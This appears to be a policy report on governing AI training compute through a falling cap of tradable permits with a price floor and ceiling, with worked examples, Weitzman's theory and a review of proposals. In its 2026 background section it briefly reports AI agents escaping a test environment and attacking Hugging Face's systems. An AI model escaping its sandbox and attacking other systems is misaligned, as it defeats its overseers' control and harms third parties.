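# Governing AI training compute with tradable permits and a price ceiling

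## Training compute, permits and price limits

AI developers train their largest models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government, or several acting together, could limit this computation. One way to do so, borrowed from carbon markets, is to issue tradable permits. A body independent of ministers and developers sets a cap on total computation for each period and issues permits that add up to it. Developers must hold permits for the computation they use, and they may trade permits with each other. The cap falls over time on a published schedule. To keep the permit price within limits, the same body sells extra permits when the price reaches a ceiling and holds permits back when the price would otherwise fall below a floor.

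### Training runs and how to measure them

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. During training, computers pass data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. Most of the arithmetic consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

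Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an NVIDIA A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real clusters run below their rated speed, but newer chips are faster than the A100.

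Developers keep buying more computation because it has produced better models. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the size of its prediction errors. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

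There is less agreement on which computation to count than on the unit. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge and varied body of data. In post-training, they fine-tune it on narrower data or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and favours behaviour that scores well. Developers also use computation for test runs and failed experiments, and after release for inference, which is the computation that goes into answering users. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

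Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that downstream developers fine-tune models so often that re-measuring compute each time would be impractical. They also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The choice of definition matters little for a duty to notify a regulator, but it matters a good deal under a permit scheme because developers could expand any excluded stage without buying permits. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

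### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas datasets, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and cloud companies can refuse to rent them out. People can also measure and report the amount of computation used. Finally, a small number of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the supply of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

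A permit scheme would depend on all of these features. The regulator has to learn that a run is taking place, count its FLOP, and be able to stop a developer that holds too few permits. Governments already use some of this leverage when they restrict chip exports or subsidise domestic chip production. Sastry and colleagues list a change in the overall pace of AI progress among the possible effects of controlling compute, but they disagree among themselves about whether the measures they describe would be desirable. They also warn that better algorithms and hardware can erode such controls, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that the controls could concentrate power and expose private or commercial information.

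### Thresholds in current law

Several laws already impose duties on AI developers based on a model's training compute. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold, and California's total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

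None of these thresholds limits how much compute a developer may use. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and meets its European duties may train another of the same size, or one ten times larger. The threshold only identifies which models need a closer look, and Heim and Koessler think it should do no more than that. They consider compute the best first filter available, but too crude a proxy for risk to determine on its own what a developer must do about a model.

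That caution matters more for a cap than for the laws it addressed, because errors in the same measurement would do more harm. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on evaluations. If a cap is too tight, a useful model may never be built, and if it is too loose, the regulator has created an expensive market that restrains nobody.

### How trading works under a cap

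Economists call the general method cap-and-trade. An example with two developers shows the mechanism; all the figures in it are invented.

Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits for a year. Each permit gives the right to use 10^25 FLOP of training compute once, including pre-training, post-training and experiments, so the cap is 10^27 FLOP. Developers A and B each receive 50 permits for free. A has a promising design and expects one more permit to be worth $30 million to it. B expects its last permit to be worth only $10 million. If B sells that permit to A for $20 million, each expects to gain $10 million.

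The gap narrows as they keep trading. A uses its first permits on its best ideas, so each further permit is worth $1 million less to it than the one before, and each permit B sells costs B $1 million more than the last. After about ten sales, both firms value a permit at $20 million, so they stop trading. A holds 60 permits and B holds 40. Each firm is roughly $50 million better off than without trade, and the total is still 100 permits, or 10^27 FLOP.

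At the end of the year, both developers report how much compute they used and surrender enough permits to cover it to the regulator, which cancels them. A developer with too few permits pays a penalty. If the rules allow banking, a developer can keep spare permits for a later year. The regulator might issue 90 permits in the second year and 80 in the third. If demand for compute keeps growing as fast as it has since 2010, even a constant cap would become more restrictive every year.

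With tradable permits, a regulator does not have to work out which developer would make better use of the computation, because firms reveal this by what they are willing to pay. Climate regulators can also ignore who buys the permits, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. With computation, the buyer can matter, because 10^27 FLOP in one model may well be more dangerous than the same amount spread over a hundred small ones, and free trade allows the richest developer to gather permits for a single enormous run. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) addresses part of this problem with risk weights, which require a developer with weaker safeguards to hold more permits for the same computation.

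### The price ceiling and the price floor

Under a fixed cap, the market sets the permit price, which can change a lot. Suppose a new training method makes every permit worth $30 million more to both firms. With the cap still at 100 permits, the price rises from $20 million to $50 million. A price ceiling limits such rises because the regulator sells extra permits at the ceiling price. With a ceiling of $35 million, the two firms would buy 30 extra permits, bringing the year's training compute to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is a hard ceiling, because the regulator sells as many permits as developers ask for. Under a soft ceiling, the regulator sells extra permits only from a fixed reserve. If the reserve held ten permits, they would sell out and the price would rise to $45 million. A price floor is the price below which the regulator sells no permits, and it works where the regulator auctions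 permits instead of giving them away. If every permit became worth $20 million less than at the start, the price of 100 permits would fall to zero. With a floor of $10 million, the firms would buy 80 permits and the regulator would keep the other 20. A floor and a ceiling together form a price band, which economists also call a price collar.

| Demand for permits | Price rule | Permits in use | Permit price |
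|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | None needed | 100 | $20 million |
| Higher | No ceiling | 100 | $50 million |
| Higher | Hard ceiling at $35 million | 130 | $35 million |
| Higher | Soft ceiling at $35 million, reserve of 10 | 110 | $45 million |
| Lower | No floor | 100 | $0 |
| Lower | Floor at $10 million | 80 | $10 million |

A hard price ceiling means the cap no longer guarantees a limit on training compute. Developers can exceed the cap whenever they are willing to pay the ceiling price. They will be most willing when training has just become more rewarding, which may be when a regulator worried about fast progress would least like to allow more of it. Economists have developed substantial theory on when it is worth giving up a firm cap to limit the permit price.

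### The calls for pacing in 2026

Such limits became a practical question in 2026, when people inside the AI companies began to ask for a slower pace. In July, employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His two reasons for slowing down were that attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. By pacing he meant slowing the growth of models' capabilities without halting it, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work. He asked for outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in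 democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call the same day (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit compute.

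Compute has been part of this debate from early on. In its analysis of the September essay, the law firm Holland & Knight lists the amount of training compute among the things coordinating companies might agree to limit. It also explains that they could hardly do so by themselves, because American courts may treat an agreement among competitors to hold back output as illegal whatever its motive. A cap imposed by a legislature would differ legally from a pact between rivals, which is one practical reason to consider public schemes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on inputs and methods, such as limits on compute or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative version of pacing so far.

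The proposals that have since moved closest to legislation would limit timing, conduct and capability, without setting an industry-wide total that firms could divide by trade. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of the essay, they include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a markedly more capable model may help improve later ones, and a power to block training when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company's retreat from a voluntary promise is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next leading model from November to January. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,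 proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted tradable permits for training compute or published a draft scheme. The evidence is firmest for the United States. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey dated 18 November by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a FRONTIER Act that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if catastrophe is imminent, and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. None of the frontier-model bills it covers would create a permit market. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November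 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge it still unclear what form the party's AI effort will take. Cap-and-trade for AI remains an idea from outside government, found in texts such as the World Economic Forum article and Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), an academic proposal concerned mainly with efficiency, energy use and access for smaller developers.

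## The case for a falling cap with a price band

A government that limits training compute has to choose the limit before it knows what the limit will cost. The value of a large training run depends on methods that researchers have not yet found and on what customers will pay for the result. A cap written in 2027 for the year 2030 could be so loose that it constrains no developer, or so tight that it blocks work worth far more than the harm it prevents. A tax on compute has the opposite problem, because it tells developers what they will pay but leaves the amount of training uncertain.

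A cap with a price band lets the regulator divide this uncertainty between the permit price and total compute. Total compute follows the published schedule as long as the price stays within the band. Outside the band, the total changes by a rule published in advance. In the small literature on AI permits, Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference, because they fear that a blanket cap on FLOP for AI development would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage leading research. A hard ceiling partly answers this objection, because developers know years ahead the most they might have to pay for a permit.

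### One year under the scheme

All the permit figures below are invented. One permit covers 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including pre-training, post-training and experiments.

In October the independent body publishes next year's cap of 100 permits, or 10^28 FLOP, along with caps of 90 and 81 for the two years after that. It also announces a price floor of $60 million and a ceiling of $150 million per permit. Developers order chips and sign power contracts well in advance, so the later caps matter to them almost as much as next year's.

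The body auctions the permits in January. Developers submit sealed bids, the body accepts the highest bids until it has allotted 100 permits, and every winner pays the price of the lowest winning bid. The body rejects any bid below a reserve price equal to the floor, so some permits stay unsold when demand is weak. *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, a report by the US Congressional Budget Office, describes another kind of floor, under which the government must buy any number of permits at a set price. The government would then have to spend public money when demand is weak, whereas a reserve price costs it only the lost sales.

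If the auction clears at $100 million, it raises $10 billion. The World Economic Forum article proposes spending part of such revenue on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. The auction also collects the money early, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper that discusses permits to build computing capacity, points out that a charge is harder to evade when firms must pay it before they build.

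Developers then use their permits for training or trade them. Suppose one developer bought 12 permits for $1.2 billion. Its main pre-training run uses six, reinforcement learning uses three, and trial runs and failures use two. It can sell the last permit or keep it. All year the body also offers extra permits at the ceiling price of $150 million each, which nobody buys while the market price is lower.

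By the end of the following March, each developer reports its total and surrenders enough permits to cover it. The penalty for falling short has to be well above $150 million per missing permit, and developers who pay it should still owe the missing permits. If they could pay $120 million and owe nothing more, that would become the real price ceiling. Because no one can untrain a model, the body might also require developers to hold permits before a very large run begins. The developer with one permit left over banks it, and the next year starts with a cap of 90.

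### The cap, the floor and the ceiling in numbers

Let developers' demand for permits be P = 400 − 3Q, where Q is the number of permits in use and P is the price of a permit in millions of dollars. The hundredth permit is then worth $100 million to the developer that uses it, and each further permit is worth $3 million less than the one before. Suppose for now that nobody banks permits.

| Situation | Demand | Cap | Price with the cap alone | Permits in use with the band | Price with the band |
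|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 400 − 3Q | 100 | $100 million | 100 | $100 million |
| Year two | 400 − 3Q | 90 | $130 million | 90 | $130 million |
| Year three | 400 − 3Q | 81 | $157 million | 83.3 | $150 million |
| Strong demand, hard ceiling | 500 − 3Q | 100 | $200 million | 116.7 | $150 million |
| Strong demand, soft ceiling with 10 in reserve | 500 − 3Q | 100 | $200 million | 110 | $170 million |
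| Weak demand | 330 − 3Q | 100 | $30 million | 90 | $60 million |

Demand stays the same through the first three years, so only the falling cap raises the price. By year three the price would pass the ceiling, so the body sells 2.3 extra permits. Strong demand in year one has a larger effect, leading developers under a hard ceiling to use a sixth more compute than the cap allows. When demand is weak, the floor removes ten permits that developers value at less than $60 million each, so the regulator gets additional restraint when it costs developers little.

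Banking would change the first three rows. Developers who expected prices to climb would buy extra permits in year one and use them in year three. If they ignored interest and looked no further than the third year, they would use about 90 of the 271 permits each year, at a steady price of $129 million, which is below the ceiling. So banking can smooth out a shortage that everyone expects, and the ceiling is mainly useful for unexpected ones.

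Banking, or saving permits for later use, may be riskier for compute than for carbon. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a theoretical paper on permit trading, concludes that regulators should allow banking for stock pollutants such as carbon dioxide, whose harm depends on the accumulated amount. Knowledge and finished models also accumulate, but a developer that saves permits for three years and uses them all on one training run could produce a sudden advance that pacing is meant to prevent. A regulator could allow banking but limit how many saved permits a developer may use in a single year.

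### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

The theory behind the price band starts with *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which Martin Weitzman asked whether a planner should order a certain amount of a good or set its price and let producers decide how much to supply. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result, since each amount corresponds to one price. They differ only when the planner must commit to one before it knows the costs.

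Weitzman's good is something desirable, so he treats clean air as the product instead of pollution. For compute, the corresponding good is restraint, meaning FLOP that developers could have used and did not. Its cost is the value they give up, and its benefit is the harm that society avoids. When costs and benefits are roughly quadratic near the best outcome, Weitzman finds that

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

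- Δ is the expected advantage of the best price over the best quantity, in money. If it is negative, the quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost of restraint, which is the cost of one more unit. It measures how far wrong the planner's estimate may be.
- C″ is the slope of that marginal cost. It is positive, because developers give up their least valuable training first and each further cut costs them more.
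- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit. It is negative, because the first cuts remove the most dangerous computation and later cuts remove less harm.

The denominator and σ² are positive, so the expression has the same sign as B″ + C″. A price is better when the marginal cost is steeper than the marginal benefit, and a quantity is better when the marginal benefit is steeper. More uncertainty makes the choice more important but does not change which instrument is better.

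In the permit market, the demand curve falls by $3 million per permit, so C″ is 3. Suppose its intercept is equally likely to be $500 million or $300 million. The permit's value is then $100 million above or below the planner's estimate, and σ² is 10,000. If every permit's worth of compute does the same harm, B″ is zero and Δ is 10,000 × 3 / 18, or about 1,667, which means a tax would be better than a fixed cap by about $1.7 billion a year. If each further permit instead does $10 million more harm than the one before, B″ is −10 and Δ is about −3,889, so the fixed cap would be better by about $3.9 billion a year.

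Nobody has measured B″ for training compute. The World Economic Forum article concedes that compute is not itself harm, and that the same amount can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. Weitzman thought prices could go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities could. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where setting a price for flights might bring far too few. Supporters of a fixed limit see catastrophic risk from AI as the same kind of case.

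The formula also assumes that surprises in costs are unrelated to surprises in benefits, which may not be true for AI. A new training method could make compute both more profitable and more dangerous. Restraint would then be most expensive when it is most useful, and developers under a tax would train more. Weitzman shows in a footnote that such a positive correlation favours quantity limits. In the example with constant harm per permit, the tax's $1.7 billion advantage disappears if every $100 million rise in a permit's value comes with a $50 million rise in its harm.

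Weitzman also found that prices do better than quantities when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a uniform price shifts production to those who can do it most cheaply. This advantage matters less in a permit market. He was comparing prices with fixed orders to each producer, and tradable permits deliver much the same saving as a price.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) found that when several governments act at once, each should still choose between a price and a quantity limit by comparing the slopes of its own marginal costs and benefits, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition looks doubtful for AI, because a published method can raise the value of compute everywhere within weeks.

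### Mixing the two

Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because planners use both and people understand both. He saw no deep reason to stop there and mentioned a two-tier price as another possibility. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, worked out a mixture of price and quantity controls for pollution. The economist William Pizer, in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997), describes it as a permit market with a hard price ceiling, the "trigger" price, at which the government sells extra permits. If the trigger price is very high, the government never sells extra permits and the result is a plain cap. If it issues very few permits at the start, it always sells extra ones and the result is a plain tax. Because the mixture can copy either policy, the best mixture does at least as well as the better of the two.

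A price band can do much better than a cap or a tax alone when the slopes of demand and harm are close. Take the same uncertain demand, with an intercept of $500 million or $300 million, and suppose that the hundredth permit does $100 million of harm and each further permit does $3 million more than the last. The two slopes are now equal, so a cap of 100 permits and a tax of $100 million perform equally well. Each loses $833 million a year compared with a regulator who knew demand in advance. A cap of 100 with a floor of $60 million and a hard ceiling of $150 million loses only about $17 million a year on average. When demand is high, developers use 116.7 permits, which happens to be the best amount. When it is low, they use 80, close to the best amount of 83.3.

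The band works well here because harm rises with compute, and so does the price at which the regulator allows more of it. The floor, the cap and the ceiling form a rough staircase that follows the harm curve, whereas a tax is a flat line and a cap is a vertical one. The example overstates the band's advantage, since it has only two possible states of demand and a ceiling in the right place. Still, the regulator can gain something without getting every number right. It could also add steps. Burtraw (2017), in slides on a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, describes one above the floor at which the regulator holds back some permits, so that supply shrinks gradually as the price falls.

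Climate models provide less support for the idea that the quantity matters. Pizer simulated thousands of possible futures for the world economy and found an expected gain of $69 billion from the best permit policy and $337 billion from the best tax, in 1989 dollars. The best mixture was only slightly better than the tax. He made the same case for a hybrid in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (2002). Weitzman's slopes explain the tax's advantage over permits. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that one year's emissions hardly change the total, so the last tonne of the year does about as much harm as the first. Applying Pizer's ranking to AI would be a mistake without knowing whether the harm from compute is as evenly spread.

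Pizer's results for badly chosen caps apply more readily to compute, because a first cap on compute is likely to be a bad guess. He tested a strict target that held emissions at their 1990 level from 2010 onward. With no trigger price, the target caused an expected loss of about $3.4 trillion. Adding a trigger price of $50 per tonne of carbon turned this into a gain of $146 billion. A trigger price of $100 per tonne still left a loss of $287 billion, less than a tenth of the loss without one. The trigger price limited the losses in futures where growth was fast and reductions were very expensive.

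Without a price ceiling, a regulator may choose a weak cap to guard against the worst case. In Pizer's simulations, the best cap without a ceiling was so generous that it had no effect in more than three-quarters of cases, because a tighter one would have been ruinous in the remaining few. When he added a ceiling, the best cap became stricter because the regulator no longer had to leave so much room for the worst case.

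Pizer also thinks governments would very likely relax a strict limit if it became extremely expensive, and firms that expect this have a reason to make their costs look high. A developer facing a compute cap with no price ceiling could likewise slow its efforts to save computation and lobby for more permits. If the law includes a ceiling, the government has already said how it will respond to high costs. Developers would still lobby, but they would have less to gain by making their costs look high.

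### Hard and soft ceilings

*Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) proposed a soft ceiling as a compromise between economists, who mostly wanted price controls, and environmental groups, which wanted a firm limit. *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system* (Fell, Burtraw and colleagues, 2012) provides the closest comparison of soft and hard ceilings. It modelled a carbon market over time, with uncertain emissions and costs, and varied the size of the reserve. Each increase in the reserve lowered expected costs by less than the one before, and a modest reserve achieved most of the saving.

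In the permit example, with strong demand and a cap of 100, the first extra permit is worth nearly $200 million to a developer, almost $50 million more than the ceiling price. The tenth is worth $20 million more than the ceiling price, and the seventeenth would be worth less than the ceiling price. A reserve of ten therefore gives developers about 84% of the benefit of an unlimited supply, while total compute exceeds the cap by 10% instead of 17%.

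This makes the soft ceiling attractive for AI, though the difference in cost between soft and hard ceilings depends on the kind of shock. According to Resources for the Future's *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, soft limits tend to give higher expected costs and more variable prices, while hard limits make emissions more variable. The difference in cost is modest in most plausible scenarios. The exception is when shocks last a long time and the supply of outside carbon credits dries up just as domestic reductions become expensive. A compute market would have no such credits, but lasting shocks seem likely because developers keep using a better training method once they have it. A reserve large enough for one exceptional year may therefore run out by the second.

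### When the price stays at the ceiling

So far, we have assumed that strong demand is occasional. Suppose instead that the intercept rises from 400 in the first year to 500, 600 and 700 in the next three, while the cap falls by 10% a year. This growth is slow compared with the fourfold annual increase in training compute since 2010 that Heim and Koessler estimated. The table compares a fixed hard ceiling with a hard ceiling that rises by 50% a year, and with a soft ceiling at $150 million with ten extra permits a year.

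| Year | Cap | Hard ceiling fixed at $150 million | Hard ceiling rising by half each year | Soft ceiling, reserve of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 permits at $100 million | 100 permits at $100 million | 100 permits at $100 million |
| Two | 90 | 116.7 permits at $150 million | 91.7 permits at $225 million | 100 permits at $200 million |
| Three | 81 | 150 permits at $150 million | 87.5 permits at $338 million | 91 permits at $327 million |
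| Four | 72.9 | 183.3 permits at $150 million | 72.9 permits at $481 million | 82.9 permits at $451 million |

Under the fixed hard ceiling, developers use 83% more compute in year four than in year one, although the cap has fallen by 27%. From the second year on, the cap has no effect on the total, and a tax of $150 million per 10^26 FLOP would produce the same compute, price and revenue. The cap would determine how much money developers kept only if the body gave the permits away instead of auctioning them.

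This is the most serious weakness of the combination. A constant tax still reduces compute use, since developers in the example would use 50 more permits each year without it. But it does not slow growth from one year to the next, which is the purpose of a pacing policy. A government could announce a falling cap and publish its schedule while compute rises every year.

A rising ceiling deals with this. Pizer's best carbon tax also rises over time, because emissions would grow in proportion to the economy under a constant tax. In the compute example, a ceiling that rises by 50% a year keeps the total close to the cap, while one that rises by 10% a year would let the total reach about 167 permits in year four. The ceiling has to keep up with what developers are willing to pay. The regulator cannot predict that, but it could raise the ceiling according to a published rule, such as a large increase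 after every year in which it sold extra permits.

Developers have a reason to hoard permits when they expect the price ceiling to rise. A developer that can buy a permit for $225 million in year two, and expects to pay $338 million in year three, will buy as many as it can and bank them. Barring developers from banking permits bought at the ceiling price would only partly help, because they could use those permits for this year's training and save the ones they bought at auction. The regulator would need to limit all banking in years before an expected rise, or limit the number of extra permits it sells at the ceiling price.

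A soft ceiling provides the second of these. With a reserve of ten, annual compute can never exceed new permits plus banked ones by more than ten. Once the reserve runs out, however, the ceiling no longer limits the price, which by year four is three times the nominal ceiling. Developers would press for a larger reserve. The consultancy Analysis Group notes that a reserve the regulator continually refills works like an unlimited supply at a fixed price, so the rule for refilling it matters as much as its initial size.

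The regulator could also keep a hard price ceiling and subtract each extra permit from later caps, so the total over several years stays the same. This is close to what economists call borrowing. *Alternative Approaches to Cost Containment in a Cap-and-Trade System* (Fell and Morgenstern, 2009) compared price limits, banking and borrowing in policies designed to reach the same expected cumulative emissions. According to Resources' *Can a Price Collar Unleash the Power of Emissions Offsets*, it found that combining borrowing with a price band could greatly reduce uncertainty about costs.

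The body can subtract extra permits from later caps without trouble only if demand falls enough in those years for developers to do without them. With steadily growing demand and a ceiling fixed at $150 million, the body sells 26.7 extra permits in year two and must cut the third cap from 81 to 54.3. It then sells 95.7 extra permits in year three, which is more than the entire fourth cap. Even a single year of high demand can cause this problem. If demand jumps in year one and then returns to normal, subtracting the 16.7 extra permits from the second cap pushes the price to $180 million. That is above the ceiling, so the subtraction itself forces the body to sell more extra permits.

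Some of these rules work better together. Suppose the ceiling rises by half each year, the body can sell at most ten extra permits a year, and developers may bank very few. In the growing market, it would sell about two extra permits in year two, between six and seven in year three, and none in year four. Total compute would fall every year and stay close to the cap. A permit would cost almost five times as much in year four as in year one, and the government would have to accept that price without refilling the reserve.

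## Permit schemes proposed for AI compute

No published design appears to combine a falling cap on training compute, a price band and an independent body that manages both. Anyone drafting such a scheme would have to combine partial designs, most of which have other aims. The World Economic Forum article is closest in what it limits, because its permits cover large training runs, but it proposes no control on the permit price. The other designs limit the running of finished models, the building of computing capacity, or the compute each company uses for research.

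### Permits weighted by risk

A World Economic Forum article by Joel Christoph, whom the Forum lists as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. The regulator identifies these runs using compute thresholds and signs of what a model can do. It then caps their total compute for a given period and auctions permits, which developers may trade. Smaller runs need no permits. The article includes no price floor or ceiling, no schedule for lowering the cap, and no description of what sort of agency the regulator would be.

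The most distinctive feature of Christoph's proposal is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the chance that people will misuse its models, and their assessment sets a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one permit costs $100 million and covers 10^26 FLOP, including pre-training, post-training and experiments. Developers A and B each want to use 10^27 FLOP. A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs eight permits and pays $800 million. B has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 15 permits and pays $1.5 billion for the same amount of computation.

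If B could bring its multiplier down to 1 by improving its security and testing, it would need five fewer permits and save $500 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on the improvements. The multiplier also affects how much developers can bid at auction. If 10^26 FLOP is worth $120 million to both developers, A can bid up to $150 million for a permit and B only $80 million, because a permit buys B less computation. Over time, compute would move towards developers with better safeguards.

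However, the reward for safety depends on the permit price. At $30 million a permit, B's improvements would save only $150 million, and if the price fell to zero they would save nothing. A price floor of $60 million would guarantee that they save at least $300 million on a run of this size. This reason for a floor does not apply to carbon markets, where every emitter needs the same number of permits per tonne of carbon dioxide.

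Risk weights also mean that the number of permits no longer fixes total compute. With 100 permits and every multiplier at 1, developers can use 10^28 FLOP. If all of them improve until their multipliers are 0.8, the same permits cover 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. A regulator might accept this if it thinks safer developers should be allowed to use more compute. A regulator that wanted to slow the growth of capabilities would have to cut the cap to 80 permits just to keep total compute at 10^28 FLOP.

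The regulator would also have to set the multiplier before anyone can test the finished model, because a developer needs its permits before or during the run. The multiplier therefore has to be based on the developer's safeguards and earlier models. A company with an excellent record would get its discount even on the run most likely to produce something unfamiliar. The regulator could reduce this danger by raising the multiplier with the size of the run, but Christoph ties it to safeguards and misuse risk.

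Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If B hides its whole run, it saves $1.5 billion. With a one-in-five chance that an audit finds the run, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 billion before hiding it loses money on average. That is a very large fine, and it comes after the training. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work into pieces that stay under the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to watch private research more broadly.

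Christoph compares his risk weights to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the same rules but doesn't create a market. Mehta's system would track effective compute at risk, the hours testers have spent attacking the models, and a score for how robust the models' alignment is. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In Christoph's market, a developer with poor safeguards can still train if it buys enough permits, whereas Mehta's rules would require it to strengthen the safeguards. A regulator could use measures like Mehta's to set the multiplier and refuse permits to developers below some minimum.

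### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use less energy and smaller ones to have a better chance to compete, so they propose capping the power that companies use for inference, or running models for customers. They exempt training because they fear holding back research, and because they argue that inference earns most of the revenue at companies such as OpenAI and causes an outsized share of AI's emissions. Companies above a set level of FLOP would have to take part. They would receive their allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay.

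Each company's allocation is

A = O × B × C

- A is the number of allowances, measured in units of power.
- O is the company's output, meaning the FLOP it uses, perhaps as a two-year rolling average.
- B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. Carbon markets often set such benchmarks from the average company or the most efficient tenth.
- C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the governing body can lower for a company that broke the rules or raise for one that uses clean energy.

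Suppose two companies each used 1,000 units of computation last year, the benchmark is one allowance per unit, and C is 1 for both. Each receives 1,000 allowances. The first has efficient equipment and needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, so it can repeat last year's work and sell 200. The second needs 1.25 per unit, so even after buying those 200 it can carry out only 960 units. Total computation falls by 2%, and the less efficient company pays the more efficient one.

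The formula does not fix total computation, though, because a company that uses more FLOP raises its own output figure and so receives more allowances later. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But if the benchmark and both companies' power needs drop by a fifth, each company receives a fifth fewer allowances and can do as much computation as before. Total FLOP would fall only if the benchmark fell faster than the companies' power needs.

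They also describe a method, called grandfathering, that does shrink the number of permits on schedule. Each company receives its historical level multiplied by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.9 applied each year, an initial 100 permits would become 90 and then 81. They prefer benchmarks because grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology. For pacing, the advantage of grandfathering is that nobody can earn more permits by computing more, if the historical level stays fixed.

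Their central result is a theorem that companies use fewer FLOP under cap-and-trade than without it. Each company wants small errors and low costs. Without regulation, it chooses its computation x to maximise

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

where x^(−k) is the model's error, k determines how fast the error falls as computation grows, and a is the cost per FLOP. The company keeps adding computation until the last unit costs as much as it gains, which happens at

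x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under cap-and-trade, each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth b. The company either buys that allowance or gives up the chance to sell it, so the cost per FLOP rises from a to a + b whether or not it received its allowances free. The best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

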